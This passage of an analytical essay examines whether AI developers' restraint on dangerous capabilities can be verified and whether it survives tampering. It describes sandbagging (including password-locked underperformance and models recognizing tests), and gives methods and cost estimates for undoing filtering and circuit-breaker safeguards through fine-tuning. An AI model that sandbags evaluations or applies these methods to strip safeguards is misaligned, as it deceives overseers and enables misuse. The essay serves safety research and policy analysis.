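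The memo is further evidence that publicity matters. Meta would have had no reason to plan the launch for when its critics were busy if it thought their attention would do it no harm. Their attention is part of *L*, and Meta apparently expected *L* to fall for a while. A company that holds back only because of *L* will reconsider whenever *L* falls, even if no rival has acted.

A lawsuit reported in September suggests that the costs have not fallen very far. Two parents and their children in Illinois and California accuse Meta of illegally using children's photos from Facebook and Instagram for the face-recognition software and to train image-generating AI models. They want to represent a larger group and seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. If a court found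 one violation for each of a million people, the damages would be between $1 billion and $5 billion. Meta calls the suit "without merit", but it faces legal costs whatever the result, even though it never released the face-recognition feature.

Ordinary customer pressure is a weaker restraint here, because most of the people at risk are not customers. Someone who buys the glasses benefits from recognizing other people, and those people bear the harm. Bystanders do care, and an iPhone app that warns of nearby smart glasses reached third place among paid apps in the US, Digital Trends reports. They can't punish Meta by refusing to buy a product they never wanted, but lawsuits and publicity give them some influence.

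Meta also could not keep face recognition off its glasses by declining to offer it. In 2024 two Harvard students connected the glasses to public face search engines and identified people automatically. Their system required some technical skill, so Meta's decision still protected people from most of its customers, but not from a determined stalker who could connect the camera to someone else's search engine.

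### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies address competition in their written safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk, the highest level in the framework, if a rival had already released a similar one.

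OpenAI attached conditions to the provision, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning resembles Kyutai's argument about voice cloning, that one more release adds little harm when people can already get an equivalent system.

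Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the provision to mean that competitive pressure drives OpenAI's decisions. Miranda Bogen, whom Fortune also quoted on persuasion, pointed to a wider pattern of late and missing safety documents and concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

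The two-company game partly justifies OpenAI's provision. Without liability, B expects 120 if it alone adds the feature, but only 90 if it knows A will copy it at once, which is less than the 100 it earns now. A credible threat to follow can therefore discourage a company from defecting first. The provision is also more honest than an absolute promise that the company would break under pressure.

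But this defense works poorly when there are many developers, because a careless one may go ahead whatever OpenAI threatens. The promise to remain more protective than a rival then sets a low standard. If the worst developer's safeguards stop 60% of misuse and everyone else's stop 90%, each of the others could drop to 61% and still keep the promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

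From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training a more powerful model if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The new policy still provided for delays when Anthropic had a significant lead and considered the risk of catastrophe serious.

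This has the same structure as Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a larger lead lets a developer take more safety precautions without falling behind. It also has the same weakness, since a company in a close race can take very few, so the policy provides the least protection when competition is most intense.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected Anthropic's explanation. Khlaaf called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. Khlaaf also argued that Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm current AI can do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors.

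The policy change can't settle this dispute, because either a company concerned only with sales or one sincerely worried about careless rivals might have made it. How Anthropic behaves when it has a lead is better evidence. In April, two months after the change, it withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave selected companies access for defensive work. That somewhat supports Anthropic's account, although selling to those companies also brings in revenue.

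Both policies mainly govern when a company may train or release a dangerous model and what safeguards it needs. Neither company's provision about rivals commits it to leaving a particular skill unoptimized. Anthropic's statements on cyber training, made when it released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, covered only those models, so the company could resume such training for later models without breaking a promise.

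### Can holding back pay for itself?

Claude Opus 5 is a possible example of profitable restraint. Anthropic did not train the model on cyber tasks and expected its cyber filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. If a model that is weaker at cyber tasks needs fewer blocks, customers are interrupted less often, and the company may gain enough business from them to make up for losing people who want cyber skills.

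*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as Anthropic's answer to some, but not all, of the customer complaints about Fable 5. Blocking requests can also make a model look worse in comparisons. In at least one of the programming tests in its launch announcement, Anthropic let the older, weaker Opus 4.8 take over whenever a filter stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5, so unnecessary blocks could lower the tested model's score.

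For the average customer, though, the improvement was probably small. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions ran without any request going to the weaker model, so at most 5% were affected. If all of those blocks concerned cybersecurity and the number of affected sessions fell by the full 85%, the share would drop to 0.75%, a difference of at most about one session in 24. Security teams would notice a much larger improvement, because their requests trigger the filters far more often than most people's.

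The 85% also does not measure the benefit of skipping cyber training, because Anthropic changed the filter's rules too. It let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but still blocked searching for flaws in compiled programs, breaking into networks and writing exploits. Anthropic has not published how many of the cyber blocks on Fable 5 concerned source code. If 70 of every 100 did, allowing that one activity would have removed 70 of the 85 blocks that disappeared, and Anthropic could have allowed it on Fable 5 too.

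Anthropic's reasons for allowing Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, as thezvi quotes them, concern who does the work. Lack of skill can't explain the decision, because finding flaws is the part of hacking at which Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5, despite having no cyber training. Programmers routinely check their own source code for flaws, while searching compiled programs is more commonly an attacker's technique. A developer can draw that distinction for any model, however it trained the model.

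Skipping cyber training may still have helped Anthropic commercially by letting it use looser filters. Anthropic calls the filters on Opus 5 "proportionally less restrictive", which suggests it took the model's weakness at writing exploits into account. A wrongly allowed request does less damage if the model would probably fail at the task, so the company can tolerate more of them. To measure the commercial effect, Anthropic could randomly give some customers the stricter filters on the same model and compare how many leave in each group. To measure how much of the loosening came from skipping cyber training, it would also have to decide what filters a cyber-trained Opus 5 would need.

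Price makes sales figures hard to interpret as well. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and came close to it on many tasks, so customers had good reasons to switch even if they had never had a request blocked. Anthropic also had little to lose from leaving the capability untrained in Opus 5, because it offered the much stronger Mythos models to customers it had approved. A smaller company with only one model would lose those customers to a rival.

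Any commercial advantage Opus 5 gained from its weak cyber skills was short-lived. Two months later, Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests, and Anthropic gave it the safeguards of its most capable models. This supports the idea that weaker cyber skills allow looser filters, but it also means that a company can keep this advantage only until general improvements strengthen the model's cyber skills.

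## How could an outsider verify that a capability was left alone?

A company is more likely to keep leaving a capability unoptimized if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. At present it mostly has to trust them. For example, Anthropic said it did not train Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but customers and competitors have only the company's word for it. Such claims are hard to check partly because "we left this capability alone" can mean three different things.

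### Three claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why the next claim doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not train for the capability | Training records, audits, proofs about the data | Spillover may have supplied the skill anyway |
| The model scores low with its safeguards off | Tests of a version that neither refuses nor blocks requests | Better instructions, tools or fine-tuning may raise the score |
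| No affordable elicitation would make it score high | Serious attempts to raise the score within a stated budget | – |

A model can have a capability that its developer didn't train for. Anthropic reported no cyber training for Opus 5, yet the model wrote 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench. Even if a model tests as weak, others may be able to strengthen it without retraining it. Llama 3.1 8B became about 50% more persuasive once a reward model chose among its replies.

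A low score doesn't prove the first claim either, because a developer may have trained for the skill and failed. The third claim covers every method within the budget, including those nobody has thought of yet, so testers can disprove it but never fully prove it. They can at least make it precise enough for someone to try to refute, as in "Nobody with $10,000 and a month of a specialist's time can get this model above 20%."

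The first claim needs the same precision. Suppose an auditor finds 200 security exercises among 100,000 programming tasks. Whether that breaks a promise not to "deliberately train" on cybersecurity depends on why the exercises are there and what counts as a cyber task. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly calls companies' published claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. A checkable promise would state which kinds of task the developer excluded, which stages of training the promise covers, and whether cyber scores influenced which version the developer chose to release.

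### Reading the training records

Anthropic already reviews part of its training data, though it does so to find bad behavior, such as exploiting loopholes in a task. For Opus 5, it used Claude Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning. These came from thousands of environments, the simulated settings in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Claude models read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the noteworthy findings. Anthropic did not report how many environments involved hacking.

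An auditor could answer that question with much less reading by classifying environments instead of episodes, because one environment produces many episodes. Classifying 4,000 environments at 15 minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a year of work. The auditor could then look more closely at borderline cases, such as debugging tasks that reward the model for crashing a program.

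It is harder to know whether the records are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a second look, and found no other case as serious.

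Anthropic probably missed the fourth incident by honest mistake, since it had disclosed the other three and had no obvious reason to leave this one out. An auditor who sees only the files a company selects will repeat such mistakes and miss anything the company prefers to hide. However, preparing files for an outsider did expose this omission.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest real example of an outside audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. That case is separate from cyber training, and the risk report covered models as of July 15, nine days before Opus 5 came out. The review is useful here for what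 it shows about access.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

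Reviewers with a single document could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusion, and could tell readers that the public version gave too favorable an impression, but they could not check the document against the company's records. In a similar review of cyber training, reviewers would read Anthropic's own description of its training tasks without seeing the tasks.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

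Outside reviewers with more access can reach a less reassuring conclusion. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

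But readers cannot fully check that work. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A laboratory would have the same reason to redact an audit of cyber training, since training methods are among its most valuable secrets. Such an audit might still be easier to publish, because the answer to a narrow question ("Did any environment reward writing exploits?") reveals little. If only the answer were published, the public would have to trust the auditor's reading of the evidence. Cotra wants evaluators to avoid this by publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

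### Proving what went into a model

Cryptography might reduce how much an outsider has to trust the developer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. In one approach, the developer commits to its data in advance and the verifier repeats parts of the training.

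Before training, the developer computes a hash of each piece of data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and gives the hashes to the verifier. It also commits to a random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, so that it can't pick convenient ones later. During training, it saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier then selects some of these segments, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint. If the developer secretly added hacking exercises to a segment, the weights should not match. Even if nothing was added, the weights never match exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently, so *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing the gradients within a tolerance for these rounding differences.

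Repeating a sample of training segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose training has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 300 at random. If 100 of the 10,000 contain hidden hacking data, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. If only 10 do, it is about 26%. A short burst of training late in development can have a large effect, so the verifier should check post-training more thoroughly than pretraining.

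A developer could also cheat before the first recorded checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a company that first trains on a private dataset and then continues on the approved one. To rule this out, the verifier has to confirm that the recorded run started from random weights.

Verifiers can use statistical methods to look for traces of training data in the finished model or its checkpoints. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just been trained on. If a document was in the training data, the model's error on it should drop at the recorded point in training and then rise partway back. This works only for documents the verifier has, so it can't reveal exercises that the developer wrote and never disclosed, which are the main worry with a promise of restraint. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025)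 says that tests of a finished model can't reliably confirm or refute that it was trained on a particular record, and concludes that developers need to commit to their data beforehand.

According to *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), earlier statistical systems can usually show only that a developer used certain data, while the paper's method can also show that the developer did not use them.

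Even so, a promise about cyber training covers a whole subject rather than a list of files. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that changing a few words of a text produces a completely different hash, although the meaning stays the same. A developer could therefore prove that it did not use one collection of hacking exercises and still have trained on a reworded copy.

ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), could help an outsider verify that a capability was left alone. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data, such as a classifier's count of hacking tasks, without seeing the data. The classifier would raise false alarms, as data filters do, so someone would still have to read the tasks it flagged.

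These proofs also depend on who supplies the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows how a company can defeat one such scheme with forged data, because the company, not the auditor, chooses the data used in the proof. It suggests having independent parties sign each record. That might work for exercises a laboratory buys, but not for those its own staff or models write.

The most immediate obstacle is the amount of computation required. Proving how a model was trained takes vastly more than proving that it produced a given answer, and *Training Witnesses* notes that several existing methods work only for tiny models. Rerunning sampled segments of the training takes less computation, but the developer must let someone handle its data and checkpoints.

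A developer could train several versions of a model and pick one for its cyber score, and even a perfect proof of how that version was trained would not reveal the selection. To rule this out, the verifier would also need records of the rejected versions and of how the developer chose among them.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Neither European nor Californian law requires a developer to tell the public which capabilities it trained for. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, among other rules.

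Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The official template organizes the summary by source. Developers name large public datasets, list the websites they collected the most text from (the top 10% of domains, for larger companies) and describe other material in general terms. A reader might learn that a model trained on a site that hosts exploit code, but not whether the developer rewarded it for writing exploits.

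The European Commission's AI Office can learn more by requesting technical documentation, which developers must provide. It covers their training methods, how they selected data and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This comes close to the first claim, but the documentation is confidential and the developer writes it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it and develop the most capable models agree to assess several risks, including cyberattacks, and report the results to the AI Office. They also agree to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it, guard against models that underperform on purpose, and in most cases involve independent evaluators. The code therefore helps verify the second and third claims more than the first.

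California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require them to describe their training data, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects certain employees who report violations. A company that lied about its cyber training might break this law if the lie concerned a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew which tasks the model trained on could expose such a lie more easily than any test of the model could.

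### Testing without safeguards

For the second claim, a tester needs a helpful-only version of the model, with the filters around it switched off. In one of its checks on Opus 5, Anthropic took chemistry and biology transcripts from a helpful-only version, but cyber transcripts from the final model. If the final model quietly put less effort into tasks that looked harmful, its cyber scores would understate its ability.

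Outsiders who can use only the public product can't separate these causes. Bellingcat, for example, could not tell why GPT-5 had done worse at geolocation. The UK AI Security Institute had better access to Opus 5 and chose its own tests, on which the model came closer to Mythos 5 than it did on most of Anthropic's tests. But the institute tested early checkpoints, not the released version. A developer could fix this by giving the tester a hash of the weights and later proving that the released model has the same hash, or by having the tester repeat a few tasks on the final version.

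### When a model underperforms on purpose

A test also measures a capability accurately only if the model does its best. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Imagine a model that can solve 60% of a set of hacking problems but recognizes the test and solves only 20%. The tester would conclude that the skill is weak, but anyone who later got the model to do its best could solve three times as many of the problems. A dishonest developer could also train a model to sandbag, for instance by making it do its best only when a prompt contains a secret password.

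Models can often recognize tests. The AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 and other models would sabotage safety research, and reported that all of them could tell its tests from real use when asked. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having a language model grade 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 200 of them from cyber tests. The grader flagged 18 as at least slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to get extra points and decided not to use it because that would be cheating. Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

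The sample was big enough to find sandbagging that mattered, provided the grader could recognize it. To lower its cyber score by 10 points, a model would have to fail on purpose in at least 10% of attempts, so 200 random transcripts should include about 20 examples. But if the model hid its intentions so well that the grader recognized only 1% of such examples, the chance of missing all 20 would be 82% (0.99²⁰). One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

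*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods in a game between two teams. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other tried to identify those models from their answers, internal activity or response to further training. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, but changing the prompts did not do so reliably.

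### Fine-tuning as a test

This result suggests a practical check, which is to fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and repeat the test. If the score jumps from 20% to 60% after one example, the model almost certainly had the skill already, because a single solution is far too little to learn hacking from.

With more examples, the result is harder to interpret. A model that reaches 60% after training on 5,000 solutions may have been hiding the skill or may have learned it from the solutions. The tester can give the same training to a second model of similar general ability that is known to lack the skill, perhaps because its developer filtered the subject out of its data. If the second model also rises to 60%, the training probably taught both of them.

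For the third claim, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning uncovered the skill or taught it, because a criminal who pays for the training gets a capable model either way. The useful result is therefore a curve showing the score the tester reached at each level of spending. These scores are only minimums, since a more skilled team might get further with the same money. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but want more research on whether it will keep working. Their models had learned to underperform through fine-tuning, and a model that developed the habit in some other way might be harder to correct.

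Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model. For a closed one, the developer has to run it or give the tester a way to change the weights.

### Does the model score lower than expected?

An outsider without access to records or weights can still compare a model's score in one subject with its general ability. In an invented example, five models whose developers did not hold back have taken a general test and a cyber test. The line that best fits their results is

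predicted cyber score = general score − 20

The residual is the actual cyber score minus the predicted one.

| Model | General score | Cyber score | Predicted cyber score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| B | 50 | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| C | 60 | 44 | 40 | +4 |
| D | 70 | 46 | 50 | −4 |
| E | 80 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| Restrained model | 70 | 38 | 50 | −12 |

The restrained model's shortfall is three times as large as any other, but it isn't convincing evidence because five comparison models leave the line uncertain. The standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 16 points on either side of the prediction, or 34 to 66, which includes the model's 38. With 20 comparison models and the same scatter, the range would shrink to about 9 points on either side, and 38 would fall outside it.

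The range also widens toward the edge of the data, where the newest models usually are. If the restrained model had scored 100 on the general test, well above all five others, the range would be about 23 points either way.

A shortfall too big to be chance can still have causes other than restraint, such as an inflated general score. A model with a true general score of 58 would have a predicted cyber score of exactly 38. If its developer had trained it on questions similar to those in the general test and raised that score to 70, the model would appear 12 points below the line without any restraint. A developer that wanted to look careful could do this on purpose.

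The model might also fall short on hacking because it is unusually good at law or medicine, which raises its general score but doesn't help with hacking. The test software might suit other companies' models better, or the model might be refusing or sandbagging. Actively reducing the capability would produce a shortfall too, and so would heavy cyber training of the five comparison models, which would raise the line.

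A tester can also miss real restraint. If the tester predicts the cyber score from programming scores alone, and the developer held back on programming too, both scores will be low and the cyber score will match the prediction.

Comparing the shortfall with those in related subjects would rule out some of these explanations. Suppose the restrained model is also 9 points below its predicted score on long programming tasks unrelated to security. Most of the 12-point shortfall would then probably reflect a general weakness at long tasks, leaving about 3 points that might be specific to hacking. Opus 5 similarly fell behind Mythos 5 on long biology research tasks as well as on exploits. Testers should publish their list of models and subjects before they see the results, so that they can't choose the comparison that gives the answer they want.

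Even a well-established shortfall is only relative. The restrained model scores lower on hacking than expected for its general ability, but still higher than models A and B. If model B was already good enough to help a criminal, the restrained model is too.

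## Does restraint survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can reveal a model's hidden abilities to testers, but it can also give a criminal an ability the developer meant to keep out. Refusal training takes little fine-tuning to undo because the knowledge is still in the model. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which takes far more training. Even so, the computing for that training has cost less than $100 in experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

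### One lesson or thousands of facts

An attacker who wants to reverse refusal training only has to teach the model to answer anyway, and every training example teaches this, whatever its subject. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. They report that attackers could undo previous safeguards for open models with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A step is one update of the model's parameters, based on a small batch of text.

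Restoring missing facts should take more training data than removing a refusal, because learning one fact about a virus does little to help a model learn the next. Suppose a model lacks 10,000 unrelated facts and has to read ten 300-token passages to learn each one. It would need 30 million tokens. If 300 examples of the same length are enough to remove a refusal, that would take 90,000 tokens, about 330 times fewer. The true difference would be smaller, because real facts are partly connected and a model can guess some from others.

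Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge recoverable. In Rathi and Radford's tests on models with 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after whole documents had been filtered out of the training data as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after individual medical words had been filtered out.

### Who can change the weights

Fine-tuning is mainly a threat to open-weight models. Withholding a component from such a model may not stop outsiders from replacing it, as they did with the encoder withheld from MegaTTS 3.

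When a company offers a model only through its own service, users can't change the weights unless the company also sells fine-tuning. If it does, it can inspect the data customers send and test the resulting model. Attackers can still try jailbreaks, which Rathi and Radford describe as easy to find even when a company screens requests and answers. Anyone who steals the weights can do everything the user of an open model can.

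Filtering can still be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that the model can search only when serving trusted users. A vetted scientist would then get the missing facts without the company training a second model. This would work less well for a skill such as writing exploits, which a model can't look up.

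### How long the filtered models held out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed the 8 to 9% of documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats.

They compared the filtered models with versions of the unfiltered model that had one of two safeguards added after training. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text while leaving its processing of other text alone. The second adds latent adversarial training to circuit breaking. An algorithm disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and the model learns to suppress it.

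The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on threat-related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well.

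Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles was enough to make circuit breaking fail quickly, but it did not change the hazardous-subject scores of models trained on filtered data. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times longer than safeguards added after training. The attack was also longer than any they found in comparable studies. But 305 million tokens is only 0.055% of the models' original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount". An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost.

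Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the missing knowledge explains this resistance. In their fine-tuning runs, a change that took little compute and left the models' answers the same could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. The runs lasted about 300 steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

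### Supplying the facts in the prompt

An attacker can also give the model the missing facts in the prompt, without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Filtered models with added circuit breaking resisted attacks that put the facts in the prompt, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes a subject. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but none of the defenses held against fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

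How much this matters depends on the reader. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the material can often read it without the model's help. That is true of a specialist, but a beginner might need the model to explain the abstract.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching a model false information about the hazardous subject. This seemed to slow later fine-tuning slightly, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with biological ideas to guess better.

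### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested the same safeguard in models that learn from proteins' amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their filters removed progressively smaller groups of proteins.

| Tier | What the filter removed | Share of the database |
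|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, plus close relatives from other organisms | 4.8% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

Two narrower tiers, for pathogens of concern and influenza A, were used only in testing. The only models trained at 3 billion parameters were an unfiltered model and models for tiers 0 and 1.

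Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with the tier 1 filter. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Learning about other proteins therefore accounted for roughly a third of the improvement on viral ones, a much weaker spillover than Claude Opus 5 showed in finding software flaws.

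The averages don't show the large differences between viruses. In the largest tier 1 model, the retrovirus family alone accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting viral sequences. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

The filter was selective but easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on the removed proteins, models of every size matched their unfiltered counterparts on average at predicting viral sequences and ranking mutations. Scores on a few individual mutation tests stayed below the unfiltered model's, by at most 0.136. Fine-tuning also slightly worsened the 650-million-parameter model's predictions for non-viral proteins, but that loss was less than a tenth of the gap it closed on viral ones.

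### From exaFLOPs to dollars

Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring the largest model's predictions of viral sequences took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs of computation (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning.

An H100, a processor widely used for AI, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision they used. They assumed that training uses 34% of that capacity, so in one hour it performs

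989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1.21 exaFLOPs

At 1.21 exaFLOPs per hour, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs take about 12 to 20 hours, which costs $46 to $79 at $4 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues give $47 to $79, and the one-dollar difference in the lower figure comes from rounding. Restoring the ranking of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which costs $16 to $23 at the same rate.

By the same arithmetic, training the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about $19,000. An attacker who starts from the filtered model would pay $79 per attempt, less than half a percent of that, so even ten failed attempts would cost under $800.

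Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. From the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, they calculate that one full fine-tuning run takes close to ten hours on an H200, a newer processor, and costs about $50 at $5 an hour. A rule of thumb gives a similar time. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or 12.6 exaFLOPs, which takes 10.4 hours at the H100 rate.

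That $50 pays for the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues treat such an attack as enough to recover the lost performance, but *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as resisting it. Full recovery might therefore cost more, though ten times as much training would still cost only about $500.

### Hard to undo and still cheap

Both papers' findings can be true because they compare filtering with different things. O'Brien and colleagues report record resistance relative to other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues consider an attacker's budget and find that anyone with $80 can undo the filtering. If removing a refusal costs 10 cents, for example, a filter that costs 500 times as much to undo still costs only $50.

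*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides a more extreme example. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Undoing the filter in the largest model took about 100,000 tokens of medical text. They trained another model on the filtered text and, at regular intervals throughout pretraining, trained it to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. At Maiwald and colleagues' rates, the computing cost rises from about a fifth of a cent to four cents.

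The 100,000 tokens are also about 1/3,000 of the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of measure. Glarou and Jaggi counted the filter as undone once the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did. A model can partly reach that level by learning the vocabulary and style of medical writing, without learning the facts it needs to answer questions. How durable a safeguard looks therefore depends on what the attacker needs the model to do.

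All these prices leave out data and skill. Maiwald and colleagues caution that their $100 estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think data could become the main obstacle. They report that the expert-made biology, chemistry and cybersecurity materials behind their tests cost more than $200,000, and suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000, the data would cost 1,000 times as much as the $50 of computing.

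For protein models this obstacle mostly disappears, because the relevant sequences are largely in public databases. This availability explains why filtering gives so little protection better than the price of computing does, since that price is similar for both kinds of model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 partly restored abilities its developers had tried to withhold by excluding data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also report in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that excluded knowledge sometimes returns quickly.

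The skill barrier may not last. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that AI coding agents are already lowering it, though suitable data may remain a bottleneck. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed to train them on dangerous tasks.

### Do larger models hold out longer?

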